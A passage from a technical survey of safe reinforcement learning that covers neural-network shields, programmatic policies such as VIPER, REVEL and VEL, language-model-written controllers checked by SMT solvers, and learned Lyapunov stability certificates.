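On seven of the 15 systems, including the DC motor, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. On the other eight, the network alone failed between 8 and 371 times, and the shield prevented every failure. This result follows from the proof if the simulator uses the same equations as the shield, so the number of interventions and any loss of performance they caused are more informative.

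The pendulum had to stay within 23° of upright. Its shield intervened 65 times where the network alone had failed 60 times, so one corrected action was usually enough to prevent a fall. In the platoon, where eight cars have to keep a safe distance from each other, the shield intervened 27 times for every failure. Zhu and colleagues found that the network often chose another unsafe action right after a correction, so the shield had to keep correcting it until the cars reached a state the network could handle. They also checked the states in which this shield intervened, and all of them were unsafe.

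The oscillator's network was much worse. It kept moving back and forth across the edge of the safe region, and the shield replaced almost 2% of its actions. According to Zhu and colleagues, 74% of these interventions prevented an unsafe decision, and the other 26%, about 24,000, were unnecessary. They attribute the unnecessary interventions to the large penalty for unsafe states in the search for the program. When the network often moves towards unsafe states, the search favours a cautious program over one that resembles the network.

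They also attribute the oscillator's 21.31% overhead to the many interventions. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because an intervention only requires evaluating one linear formula, and 98% of the steps had none. But the shield has to evaluate its polynomial at every step. With 18 variables and degree 4, the polynomial has up to 7,315 terms, while the oscillator's network has only about 50,000 weights. The platoon's polynomial is smaller and its network is about six times larger, so the check adds proportionally less overhead.

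Since the program is already safe, whether to keep the network depends on how much better it performs. On CartPole, the shielded network took about 7 seconds to settle, while the program alone took 19. The shielded network was faster on all 15 systems, although the difference was negligible for the DC motor. The search that produced the programs rewarded safety and similarity to the network rather than speed, so a linear controller tuned to settle quickly might outperform them.

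### Choosing the degree of the polynomial

An invariant of higher degree can usually fit the safe region more closely. In two variables, a bounded invariant of degree 2 is an ellipse. If the safe region is a square, the largest ellipse inside it covers 79% of its area. The curve x⁴ + y⁴ = 1 reaches further into the corners and covers 93% of the square around it, and x⁸ + y⁸ = 1 covers 98%. A real invariant must also fit the system's motion, but its shape alone limits how freely the network can act.

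Zhu and colleagues compared invariants of degree 2, 4 and 8 on three systems, with a two-hour time limit. For the pendulum, they found no invariant of degree 2. Degree 4 took 22.6 seconds, and degree 8 took only a second longer and reduced interventions by 24%. For the platoon, degree 2 took 173 seconds, and degree 4 took 540 seconds and reduced interventions by 14%. They found no invariant of degree 8 for the platoon within the time limit.

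The reason is the number of coefficients. Each monomial of degree at most d in n variables is a product of d factors, each of which is either a variable or 1. The number of different monomials is therefore

(n + d)! / (n! · d!)

For degree 8, this gives 45 monomials with the pendulum's 2 variables and 735,471 with the platoon's 16. The sum-of-squares solver also has to find the matrix Q, which has a row for every monomial up to half the degree. For the platoon, raising the degree from 4 to 8 increases Q from 153 rows to 4,845, and its independent entries from about 12,000 to 11.7 million.

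Even when the solver finds a higher-degree invariant, checking it can take too much computation. For the self-driving car, degree 8 reduced interventions by only 4% but raised the overhead from 7% to 27%. With four variables, the shield has to evaluate up to 495 terms at every step for degree 8, compared with 70 for degree 4.

With degree 4, the pendulum's shield intervened 40,542 times in this comparison but 65 times in the main experiment, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The comparison's counts may still show how the degrees compare, but not how often a shield would intervene in practice.

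### Using an old network in a new environment

If a system changes after training, building a new shield can be quicker than training a new network. Zhu and colleagues trained larger networks, with hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons, and then changed the systems without retraining the networks.

| Change | Failures without shield | Time to build new shield | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 |
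| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 |
| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 |
| Self-driving car: added obstacle | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 |

Training one of these networks took at least 1,500 seconds. The new shields prevented all the failures, but some had to intervene very often. With the added obstacle, the shield replaced about 2% of all actions, presumably because the network had never learned to avoid it.

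These results also support the claim that the proof doesn't get harder as the network grows. The pendulum's network had over 20 times as many connections as it did in the main experiment, yet building its shield took about half as long. The comparison isn't exact, because the main experiment needed three formulas and these shields needed only one.

However, someone has to notice the change and update the shield's equations. Otherwise, the shield will keep predicting the motion of the old pendulum.

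### Predictions that are wrong or too cautious

Suppose the cart's motor is 10% stronger than the model assumes. At x = 0.6, the network outputs u = −15, and the shield's model predicts that the cart will move to −0.9, which is inside the invariant. The cart actually moves to −1.05, which is outside the invariant, so the proof no longer applies. A program written as a list of invariants would abort there. The modeling error affects both the check and the fallback, since they depend on the same equations.

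One remedy is to assume a range of possible motors and allow an action only if it is safe for all of them. This protects against the error but makes the shield more cautious than it needs to be for the real motor. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the shield less cautious by narrowing the range as the system takes measurements.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s and can accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and its controller chooses an action once a second. If the brakes are guaranteed to slow the train by at least 1 m/s², accelerating is safe when at least 241 metres remain, because the train covers 20.5 metres during the next second and then needs 220.5 metres to stop from 21 m/s. If only 0.5 m/s² of braking is guaranteed, the train needs 461.5 metres. If measurements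 later establish that the brakes provide at least 0.9 m/s², the limit falls to 265.5 metres.

The proof treats the bound on the brakes as an unknown, so a better bound doesn't require a new proof. Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds can only enlarge the set of safe states. Otherwise, a tighter bound could leave a train in a state that the proof no longer covers. Because measurements are noisy, the bounds come from statistical inference, and the final guarantee is a probability of staying safe.

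Their method proves safety for the differential equations themselves, so it avoids the errors of Euler's method. But an expert has to write the control rule, find an invariant and complete the proof with a proof assistant. Zhu and colleagues search for the program and the polynomial automatically.

### Shields for hundreds of variables

In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Xiong and Jagannathan, two members of the 2019 team, tried to extend shields to much larger systems. They dropped the polynomial and no longer imitated the network. Their safe controllers come from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard calculation that finds the linear controller that minimizes deviation and effort combined. The 2019 paper had noted that LQR controllers regularly break safety limits because the calculation ignores unsafe regions. Xiong and Jagannathan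 therefore generate a varied family of these controllers and search for a sequence they can prove safe, in which the controller can change every 100 steps.

The proof follows the set of reachable states forward in time. For a linear system, this only requires multiplying matrices. With 896 variables, such a matrix has about 800,000 entries, while a polynomial of degree 4 would have about 27 billion terms.

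The shield treats the network's influence as noise. Xiong and Jagannathan prove the linear controllers safe under more noise than the system really has. At each step, the shield compares the states that the network's action and the safe controller's action would lead to. It allows the network's action if the difference plus the real noise stays within the amount allowed for in the proof, or if the action is certain to return the system to the set of starting states. The check covers every state that the real noise could produce, while the algorithm printed in Zhu and colleagues' paper checks a single predicted state.

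This method produced a proof for a system with 896 variables in 49 minutes on average. On 13 of 20 smaller or similar systems, the 2019 tool found no verified controller within an hour. But all of these systems are linear with added noise, which suits the newer method. The largest consists of 32 copies of a 28-variable helicopter model with random offsets, so it is probably easier than a single machine with 896 interacting variables. The guarantee also covers only 500 or 1,000 steps, whereas a barrier function covers unlimited time.

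Xiong and Jagannathan also kept the shield on during training. This prevented all safety violations, whereas ordinary training led to violations on every system, including more than 860,000 for a drone in wind. With their shields on, the resulting controllers earned more reward than the ordinary networks on 19 of 24 systems.

### Making sure a safe action exists

A shield built from an invariant can always fall back on its program. If the user gives the shield a list of rules instead, the rules may conflict and leave no permitted action. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check for this before deployment. They treat the robot's observations as an opponent's moves and prove that some permitted action exists whatever the robot observes. The water-tank game involves the same check, but their method handles continuous values.

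Kim and colleagues tested their shield mainly on a robot that uses distance sensors to find its way among obstacles. With only the collision rules, the shield cut a well-trained network's collisions from 3% of runs to none, but the robot reached its target in 87% of runs with or without it. In many runs that would have ended in a collision, the shielded robot moved back and forth until time ran out. Adding a rule against repeating an action in the same place raised success to 90%. When the shield also chose the permitted action closest to the network's, success rose to 92%.

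The extra rule can make the shield unsound, because it may forbid the only action that avoids a collision. In one configuration, the shield always found a permitted action during 500 test runs, but the formal check showed that it could run out of permitted actions. A configuration that passes the check can still fail if the robot's sensors miss something. A network without access to the distance sensors collided in 78% of runs, and the full shield reduced this to 1%. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to gaps between the sensor beams. They also say their shield is too slow for real-time use.

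### Doing more of the work in advance

Several methods from 2026 are designed to reduce the work a shield does at run time. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a system that does the computationally demanding analysis once, before deployment, by verifying part of the network's input space. At run time, the network acts unchecked in that part, and the shield examines actions only in the rest.

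*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) instead repairs the certified system when it meets a new obstacle. The repair is permanent, whereas a shield has to intervene each time the system meets that obstacle. In one test of 200 runs, repair took 95.7 seconds in total and succeeded every time, while shielding took 573.2 seconds and succeeded in 97% of runs. Repair would probably save less time compared with a shield that only evaluates a polynomial, since most of the 2019 shields added less than 10% to the running time.

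For controllers that choose one action per cell, ReachECO takes this approach furthest by storing the corrected actions in the controller itself. Kresse and colleagues compare the result to a shield compiled in advance, which needs no safety calculations or backup controller at run time.

Other recent shields address systems whose exact equations are unknown. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) learns a set of states in which the system is likely to remain, and represents continuous states by points on a grid. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves its shield sound even if an adversary chooses among the possible transition probabilities. Both rely on a finite abstraction, the kind of model that Zhu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

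*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps the states and actions continuous, but replaces the proven invariant with a trained function that predicts whether the system will stay safe over a limited number of steps. This shield can correct actions in the same way, but a safety guarantee would need a separate proof that the function's predictions are correct.

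## VIPER, REVEL and Marvel: other ways to learn policies written as programs

A short program is usually easier to verify than a network, however the program was produced. Zhu and colleagues fit a program to a finished network and prove the program safe before deployment. Other systems run the verifier at a different stage. VIPER runs it once the program is complete, REVEL runs it repeatedly during training, and Marvel and its successors make it part of the training loss.

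### VIPER: copying a network into a decision tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, which turns a trained network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state that ends in an action. Like the search of Zhu and colleagues, VIPER compares the tree with the network in states that the tree visits, using an existing method called DAgger. The network plays first, and VIPER fits a tree to its choices. Then the tree plays, the network labels each state the tree reaches with the action it would have taken there, and VIPER fits a new tree to all the data so far. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER did this for 80 rounds of 10 games each.

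DAgger treats all mistakes alike, although most of them hardly matter. In Pong, a wrong move while the ball is far away can be corrected, but a wrong move just before it arrives loses the point. VIPER weights each state s by

V(s) − the minimum of Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here V(s) is the network's expected total reward starting from s, and Q(s, a) is its expected total reward if it first takes action a. If the worst action reduces the expected reward from 10 to 9.9 in one state and from 10 to 2 in another, the weights are 0.1 and 8. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the second state appears 80 times as often as the first.

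Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which a player starts in the middle of a row of squares. The largest reward is one square before the left end, and the player has to step down there to collect it. A slightly smaller reward is at the right end. The network goes left and steps down. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network in every square along the way except the one where the network steps down, so it earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the network almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward. Counting mistakes favours the first policy, while weighting each mistake by the reward it loses favours the second.

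The weighting also made the trees smaller. To play Atari Pong perfectly, VIPER needed 769 nodes and unweighted DAgger needed 7,967.

### What VIPER proved about Pong and CartPole

Atari Pong has no published equations of motion, so Bastani and colleagues proved that a decision tree never loses a simplified version in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball starts in the upper half of the screen, which is 20 units high, and its vertical speed is at least 1 unit per step. If the paddle never misses, the ball must be back in the upper half within 40 steps. The same argument then applies again, so a proof about 40 steps is enough to cover unlimited time.

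Within each region of the state space, the ball's motion and the tree's action both follow linear rules. The SMT solver Z3 can handle these rules exactly, so any counterexample it finds is real. The 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a starting state near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The original network didn't fail from this state, though nobody could check whether it fails from others.

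Bastani and colleagues examined the failure by hand and found that they could fix it either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this situation or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Every check took less than five seconds. The first repair was possible because someone could read the tree and see which decision was wrong.

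The CartPole results are weaker. A tree with one test and two possible actions kept the pole up for all 200 steps of every test run. Z3 proved it safe in 1.5 seconds, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the equations of motion.

They also wanted to prove that the cart and pole settle at rest, but this was false for both the tree and the network. They trained another tree, with a linear formula at each leaf, to imitate a controller based on the linear-quadratic regulator. The proof for this tree covers all starting states in which no variable exceeds 0.03, again for an approximation of the equations. It only applies where the tree uses the formula for the leaf that contains the resting point, so it is a proof about one linear controller.

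For Atari Pong, the VIPER paper could check only local robustness, meaning how far the inputs can change from a given state before the tree's action changes. This took under 2.9 seconds per state. For a neural network trained on the same game, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

The drawbacks of using trees are clearer on a harder task. For a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, VIPER's tree earned a reward of 4,014, only 4% less than the network's 4,189. But the tree had 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues give no proof for it. A tree that tests one variable at a time and has a fixed action at each leaf divides the state space into boxes, much as Trainify does, so a smooth response requires many leaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that trees this deep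 can't be called interpretable, because nobody could work through their calculations by hand.

### Programs found by search

A program can express smooth responses more compactly than a decision tree with fixed actions, but finding a good program is harder because small changes to its structure can completely change its behaviour. PIRL, from *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), uses a trained network to guide the search. It starts with one program and repeatedly moves to a similar program that imitates the network more closely. Like VIPER, it runs the current program and adds the situations that program encounters to the data used for imitation.

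According to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the resulting programs perform worse than the networks they imitate. Some of this loss may come from the search for a program rather than from the limits of the programming language. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) skip the search. They train a small ReLU network with standard algorithms, then rewrite it as a program. They can do this because a program can test whether each ReLU's input is positive, and once those results are known, the rest of the calculation is linear. Their programs were at least competitive with those from PIRL-style methods and often far better. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so the programs are short only for small networks.

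*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduces PROPEL, which improves a policy with gradient steps in a larger space that includes neural policies, finds a program that imitates the result, and starts again from that program. It therefore doesn't depend on a single finished network. The imitation step is called projection because it looks for the nearest policy that the language can express. PROPEL doesn't require the program to be safe, and REVEL adds that requirement.

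### REVEL: keeping the controller safe while it learns

A controller that is proved safe after training may have crashed many times while it was learning. To prevent this on a real machine, every intermediate version must be safe too. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) reports that leading verifiers couldn't verify any of its benchmark networks within half an hour, so verifying a network after every update wasn't feasible.

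REVEL combines a network f with a program g and an inductive invariant φ that proves g safe. It also uses a worst-case model P#, which gives a set containing every possible next state. The combined controller is

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) lies inside φ, and g(s) otherwise

This is a shield like that of Zhu and colleagues, but REVEL replaces the program as training proceeds. It starts with a safe program written by hand and repeats these steps:

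1. **Lift.** Train a network to imitate the program, and combine the two as above.
2. **Update.** Improve the network with ordinary gradient steps, leaving the program and its invariant unchanged.
3. **Project.** Find a new program that imitates the combined controller more closely, together with an invariant that proves it safe.

The safety of h depends only on g and φ, so the gradient steps can change the network in any way without making h unsafe. REVEL needs the verifier only for the projection, where it checks a piecewise linear program, which uses a different linear formula in each region of the state space. To imitate the network better, REVEL splits a region in two and fits a formula to each part.

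While fitting a formula, REVEL proves a range of coefficients safe at once. Suppose the cart's program is u = −2x and the improved network behaves more like u = −5x. For every k from 1 to 3, the program u = −kx moves the cart from x to between 0.7x and 0.9x, so all of these programs keep it within [−1, 1]. A gradient step can then take k as far as 3, after which REVEL checks a new range around 3. This way, REVEL only has to verify programs close to the ones that training produces.

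### What REVEL prevented and what it cost

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten tasks and compared it with two methods without worst-case guarantees, DDPG and CPO. DDPG is a standard learning algorithm, used here with a penalty for violations, and CPO tries to keep the expected number of violations below a limit. The table gives the average number of violations per training run for DDPG and CPO, and the time REVEL spent on its networks and programs.

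| Task | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | REVEL, network updates | REVEL, program updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 s | 5,315 s |
| Road with speed limit | 0 | 0 | 954 s | 9,401 s |
| The same in two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 | 1,015 s | 19,492 s |
| Road with noise | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 962 s | 12,793 s |
| The same in two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 935 s | 25,514 s |
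| Obstacle beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 | 4,332 s | 27,818 s |
| Obstacle on the route | 96 | 118.6 | 4,365 s | 21,661 s |
| Pendulum with speed limit | 92.4 | 9,906 | 1,292 s | 113 s |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 1,097 s | 56 s |
| Driving around an obstacle and back | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s |

REVEL should have no violations as long as the simulator stays within the worst-case model. The guarantee in these experiments covers a fixed number of steps, although an inductive invariant could, by definition, cover unlimited time.

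REVEL's controllers performed about as well as DDPG's or better on seven of the ten tasks. Updating the program instead of keeping the original shield helped on four tasks, two of them by a large margin. In cruise control, for example, the original shield made the car brake early, while the updated one let it get closer to the car in front before braking. On the other six tasks, the extra verification apparently brought little benefit.

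REVEL spent most of its computing time finding new programs, even though it did this only five times per run. This step took 87% of the time on average across eight tasks. For the noisy road in two dimensions, it took seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for the network. Someone also has to write the first safe program and a piecewise linear worst-case model by hand.

Using a small language hurts REVEL less than VIPER, because REVEL's final controller still contains the network. The language limits only how closely the program can follow the network and how large an invariant the verifier can find for the program. If the program is too crude, the shield will block safe actions.

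Anderson and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the amount by which the average cost of REVEL's programs exceeds the cost of the best program, g*:

E[(1/T) · ΣJ(gᵢ)] − J(g*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ)

J is the expected cost of a policy, T is the number of rounds, and ε measures the error in the projection. σ² and β bound the variance and the sampling bias of the gradient estimates, L bounds how fast the gradient of the cost can change, and ζ bounds the probability that the shield acts. ζ appears because the network learns nothing from an action chosen by the program. More rounds reduce only the 1/T term, so frequent intervention can leave a gap that further training doesn't close.

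The theorem is of limited use for the experiments because, with five rounds, 1/T is still 0.2. The bound also applies to the programs, but REVEL returns a network with a shield. In addition, g* is the best program, which might be much worse than the best network. Finally, the theorem assumes that the combined controllers form a vector space, so averaging two of them gives another. This fails even for a simple obstacle, because if one safe controller passes on the left and another on the right, their average may drive straight into it.

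### Marvel and VEL: training on the verifier's worst case

In REVEL, the verifier rejects unsafe programs, but the gradient steps still optimize reward. Marvel, from *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification* (2022), instead trains a program's coefficients to reduce the worst violation in an abstraction of the closed loop. This is ART's correctness loss applied to a program and the system it controls. *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) describes VEL, a tool of the same design, and gives detailed results.

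VEL's programs consist of linear formulas and linear if-else tests. It takes its first program from the method of Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, which learns the program's structure and coefficients together without a network to imitate. One result, for an oscillator with position x₁ and velocity x₂, is

if 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0, return 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35

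else return 11.01x₁ − 13.50x₂ + 8.71

The second formula pushes the oscillator away from an unsafe region, and then the first brings it to the target. This program worked in extensive simulations, but the verifier Flow* failed to prove it correct. Flow* computes a set that contains every reachable state at each step, and this set kept growing until it no longer fit inside the target.

The loss measures how far the reachable sets violate the requirements. For a condition A·x ≤ b, the loss of a state is max(A·x − b, 0), and the loss of a set is the largest value in a box around it. For example, if the last box extends to x₁ = 0.08 and the target ends at 0.05, the loss is at least 0.03. Each step has a loss for the unsafe region, and the last step also has a loss for the target. The loss for the whole run is the largest of these. If it is zero, the program is proved correct, by the same argument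 as for ART.

Like ART, VEL trains the controller to reduce overestimates as well as real violations. Even if the current coefficients are already safe, it might find others that make the system easier for Flow* to track. Ordinary learning algorithms don't optimize for this because they don't compute the overestimate. They also use the system's state only at the moments when the controller acts, while Flow* covers the motion in between.

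ART can calculate how each weight affects its loss, but Flow* doesn't provide derivatives. VEL therefore uses the same kind of random search as Zhu and colleagues, except that each trial is an attempted proof instead of a simulation. This search would be very slow for a network. One attempt for a small network controlling the oscillator took more than 100 seconds with either the Verisig or ReachNN* verifier, while the final proof for the program took 1.7 seconds.

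VEL found provably correct programs for all 14 of its benchmark problems. Seven of the initial programs passed immediately, and the other seven took between 2 and 196 seconds to train and verify. The table shows some of these results, along with the times for verifying ordinary networks on the same tasks.

| Task | Final proof | Training and proofs | Network, ReachNN* | Network, Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
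| Oscillator | 1.7 s | 26 s | Undecided | Undecided |
| Cruise control | 5.6 s | 196 s | Undecided | 1,512 s |
| Quadrotor | 2.2 s | 17 s | Not supported | 697 s |
| Tora, staying near rest | 0.9 s | 151 s | Undecided | Undecided |
| Mountain car | 233 s | None needed | Not supported | 52 s |

Wang and Zhu don't intend this to rank the tools, since the networks weren't trained to be verifiable. Some of the proofs also cover a very small range of starting states. In the oscillator task, the position and velocity each start within a range 0.02 wide. VEL can also stop improving while its loss is still above zero, as ART did on its collision dataset.

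VEL's programs are small, but Wang and Zhu say that the method VEL starts from achieves rewards comparable to or better than those of deep networks. VEL's own training could still reduce the reward, because its loss covers only the correctness requirements and has no equivalent of ART's accuracy loss. Wang and Zhu report times and correctness losses for the finished programs but not rewards.

The printed program is also slightly misleading, because VEL blends the two formulas near the boundary between them to keep the output smooth. At x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = 0.356, for example, the formulas give about −4.06 and 1.70, and the controller outputs −1.18. The proof applies to the blended controller, so an engineer who copied the if-else statement literally would be using a controller that hasn't been proven correct.

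For three of the problems, the proof covers unlimited time. It shows that every run starting in a certain box stays safe and ends in the same box, so the controller can repeat the run forever. *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* (Wang and Zhu, 2025) extends this idea to tasks with several stages, such as a mountain car that must shuttle between two positions. The system trains one controller for each direction and proves that each ends its trip in a state from which the other is proved to work. Together, these proofs about single short trips cover endless shuttling.

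### Controllers proposed by language models

A language model can also write the program. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write Python controllers for hot steel rolling, in which a mill thins a slab over several passes. The controller chooses how much to reduce the thickness in each pass, how long to wait, and how fast to roll. After each attempt, the model received detailed results from a simulator, then revised its program or tried another strategy. Over 52 runs, its best program scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple handwritten program. The paper did not compare the programs with a neural controller.

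As part of a larger set of checks, the researchers then checked 174 of the programs with Z3, which took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. Z3 proved three properties for all 174: the controller never rolls the slab thinner than the target, never exceeds the permitted reduction, and never requests a negative reduction. It proved two further properties for only some of the programs, and for most of the others the researchers relied on random tests.

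All three proven properties concern single actions, so they don't rule out problems that depend on what the mill does next. The best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, compared with 4 times for the handwritten program. It also got stuck in 5 of 42 tests under unfamiliar conditions. In one, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, the target was 2 mm, and the largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm, so the slab was 0.000015 mm too thick to finish in one pass. The program output a reduction of 0.5 mm, which the simulator ignored because it was below the 1 mm minimum, and the same thing happened at every later step. A program that never finishes can still satisfy all three safety properties, but Siboni and colleagues note that one more line in the specification would have exposed the fault.

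An early version of their checking software reported proofs of another property for 63 programs, but these proofs were invalid because the software used outdated values for code it couldn't translate and so treated the action as constant. The corrected version couldn't prove the property for any program.

Here the language model never received the proof results. *BarrierBench* (2025) describes a full CEGIS loop, in which a language model proposes barrier functions and an SMT solver checks them.

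Letting a language model write the specification is riskier than letting it propose a program or a barrier function, because a verifier can't detect that it has proved the wrong requirement. Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, use one model to translate a plain-language task into input for software that constructs the controller, and a second to check the translation against the original request. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) combines the highest-ranked translations into one specification and returns a controller only if it can satisfy all of them. It uses past examples to choose how many translations to combine, so that the risk of returning a controller that violates the user's intended requirement stays below a chosen limit. The method that constructs the controller is sound, but the guarantee about the user's intended requirement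 is statistical and assumes that new requests resemble the examples.

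## Learning a controller together with a proof of stability

Many of the proofs so far show only that a system avoids unsafe states. The shielded cart, for example, stayed on its track but never settled at the centre. A stability proof shows that a system started anywhere in some region reaches its target and stays there. Several methods train a controller and the certificate for such a proof at the same time. The trained network then controls the system directly, without a program to replace or guard it. Researchers have tried both counterexamples and region splitting with the same simulated systems and networks of the same size, so the two approaches are easier to compare here than elsewhere.

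### The condition at each step

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For a system that moves in steps from x to x′, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, also require

V(x′) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x)

where κ is a fixed fraction. V therefore loses at least this fraction of its value at every step, and after t steps it is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. For the cart with u = −2x, V(x) = x² falls to 0.64x², so the condition holds for any κ up to 0.36. After ten steps, V is down to about 1% of its starting value. A barrier function only has to avoid increasing, so it can't show that the cart settles.

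The condition also has to hold throughout a set that the system never leaves. Suppose V = x² + 100y², and the condition is known to hold only in the box where x and y are between −1 and 1. A step from (0.5, 0.9) to (3, 0.5) lowers V from 81.25 to 34, but it ends outside the box, where V may rise again.

The usual solution is to take the set S of all states in a box B where V is below some threshold ρ. If V falls at every step from S and every such step ends in B, the next state is also in S. S is then an inductive invariant in which V shrinks towards zero, so every state in S belongs to the region of attraction. The true region may be larger, and much of the work in this field tries to enlarge S.

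### A learner and a falsifier

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, applied CEGIS to this problem. They worked in continuous time, where the rate of change of V along the system's motion, written V̇, has to be negative. Their learner samples N states and adjusts the controller and V by gradient descent to reduce a loss called the Lyapunov risk:

(1/N) · Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ))] + V(0)²

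The terms in the sum are positive only at states that violate a condition, and the last term pushes V to zero at the target.

A risk of zero shows only that the sampled states satisfy the stability conditions. The falsifier, an SMT solver called dReal, therefore searches the whole domain for states that violate them, and any it finds join the samples for the next round of training. Because dReal works to a small numerical tolerance, it may report a spurious violation, but when it reports that there are none, that is always correct. A spurious violation does no harm because it only adds another training sample.

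The states closest to the target are the hardest to check, because V and V̇ both approach zero there. For the cart, suppose V = x², κ = 0.1, and the verifier can bound u = −2x only with intervals. For x between a and b, its upper bound on the next position is b − 0.2a, so the proof needs (b − 0.2a)² ≤ 0.9a². This holds for the box from 0.9 to 1 but not for the box from 0.5 to 1. Since b can be at most about 1.15 times a, the boxes must shrink in proportion to their distance from the target. It takes about 17 boxes to get from 1 to 0.1 and another 17 to get to 0.01, so no finite number of boxes can cover all the states down to zero.

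Chang and colleagues avoided this by leaving out a small ball around the target. They call the states inside it physically insignificant, but for the pendulum the ball has a radius of 0.2 by their definition, which allows an angle of about 11°. A proof with such a gap shows that the system gets close to its target. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a similar neighbourhood and note that this can give practical stability but doesn't establish convergence to the target itself. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) criticizes earlier certificates for the same gap and claims to cover every state in its domain.

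For the pendulum, Chang and colleagues proved their conditions up to a distance of 6 from upright, while the region from a sum-of-squares polynomial was an ellipse 1.75 long. The falsifier took less than a tenth as long as the learner on all four of their tasks. On two tasks, they had to relax the conditions slightly because dReal had numerical problems. Their controllers were almost always linear and started from the LQR solution, so usually only the certificate was a neural network.

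FOSSIL is a general tool that uses this loop. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes a version that covers Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and other certificates, for systems that change continuously or in steps. It trains neural networks as candidate certificates and uses an SMT solver to prove or refute them.

The new version of FOSSIL can also train the controller. Abate contrasts this with control Lyapunov functions, which prove only that a suitable action exists in every state, so a computer has to find that action while the system runs. For example, V = x² is a control Lyapunov function for the cart because u = −2x would make V decrease, but this doesn't prove that another controller, such as u = −25x, would do the same. FOSSIL checks the certificate against the particular controller it has trained.

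### Certificates for systems that move at random

Wind or an uneven motor can make V rise for a step even when the system settles in the long run. Certificates for random systems, called supermartingales, therefore require the average of V over the possible next states to be no higher than its current value. Abate lists versions of this rule for several purposes, such as proving that a system reaches its target with probability one or that the probability of an accident stays below a limit.

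Suppose the cart's motor is erratic, and each step moves the cart from x to either 0.5x or 1.1x with equal probability. V = x² then rises by 21% in half of all steps, but it falls by 27% on average, because the average of 0.25x² and 1.21x² is 0.73x². This average decrease is enough to prove that the cart settles at the centre with probability one.

The same function also bounds the probability that the cart leaves the track. If V is never negative and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches a value λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. A cart that starts half a metre from the centre has V = 0.25, and the edge of the track at two metres has V = 4, so the probability of ever reaching the edge is at most 1 in 16. The function V = |x|⁷ also falls on average, by about 2%, and gives a bound of 1 in 16,384. The bound can depend heavily on the choice of certificate, which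 is one reason to search for a certificate by training.

Verification is harder here because it involves checking a condition on averages. Abate describes an alternative that derives a statistical guarantee from the training samples, without an SMT solver. This scales better and doesn't need the system's equations, but it leaves a small probability that the certificate is wrong.

### Cheap counterexamples and a proof at the end

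*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses neural networks for both the controller and the certificate. A mixed-integer solver, which treats each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases, finds the states with the worst violations. Training then either adds these states to a growing list or directly reduces the largest violation. But the solver must run repeatedly during training, and according to Yang and colleagues, it requires a piecewise linear approximation of the system's equations.

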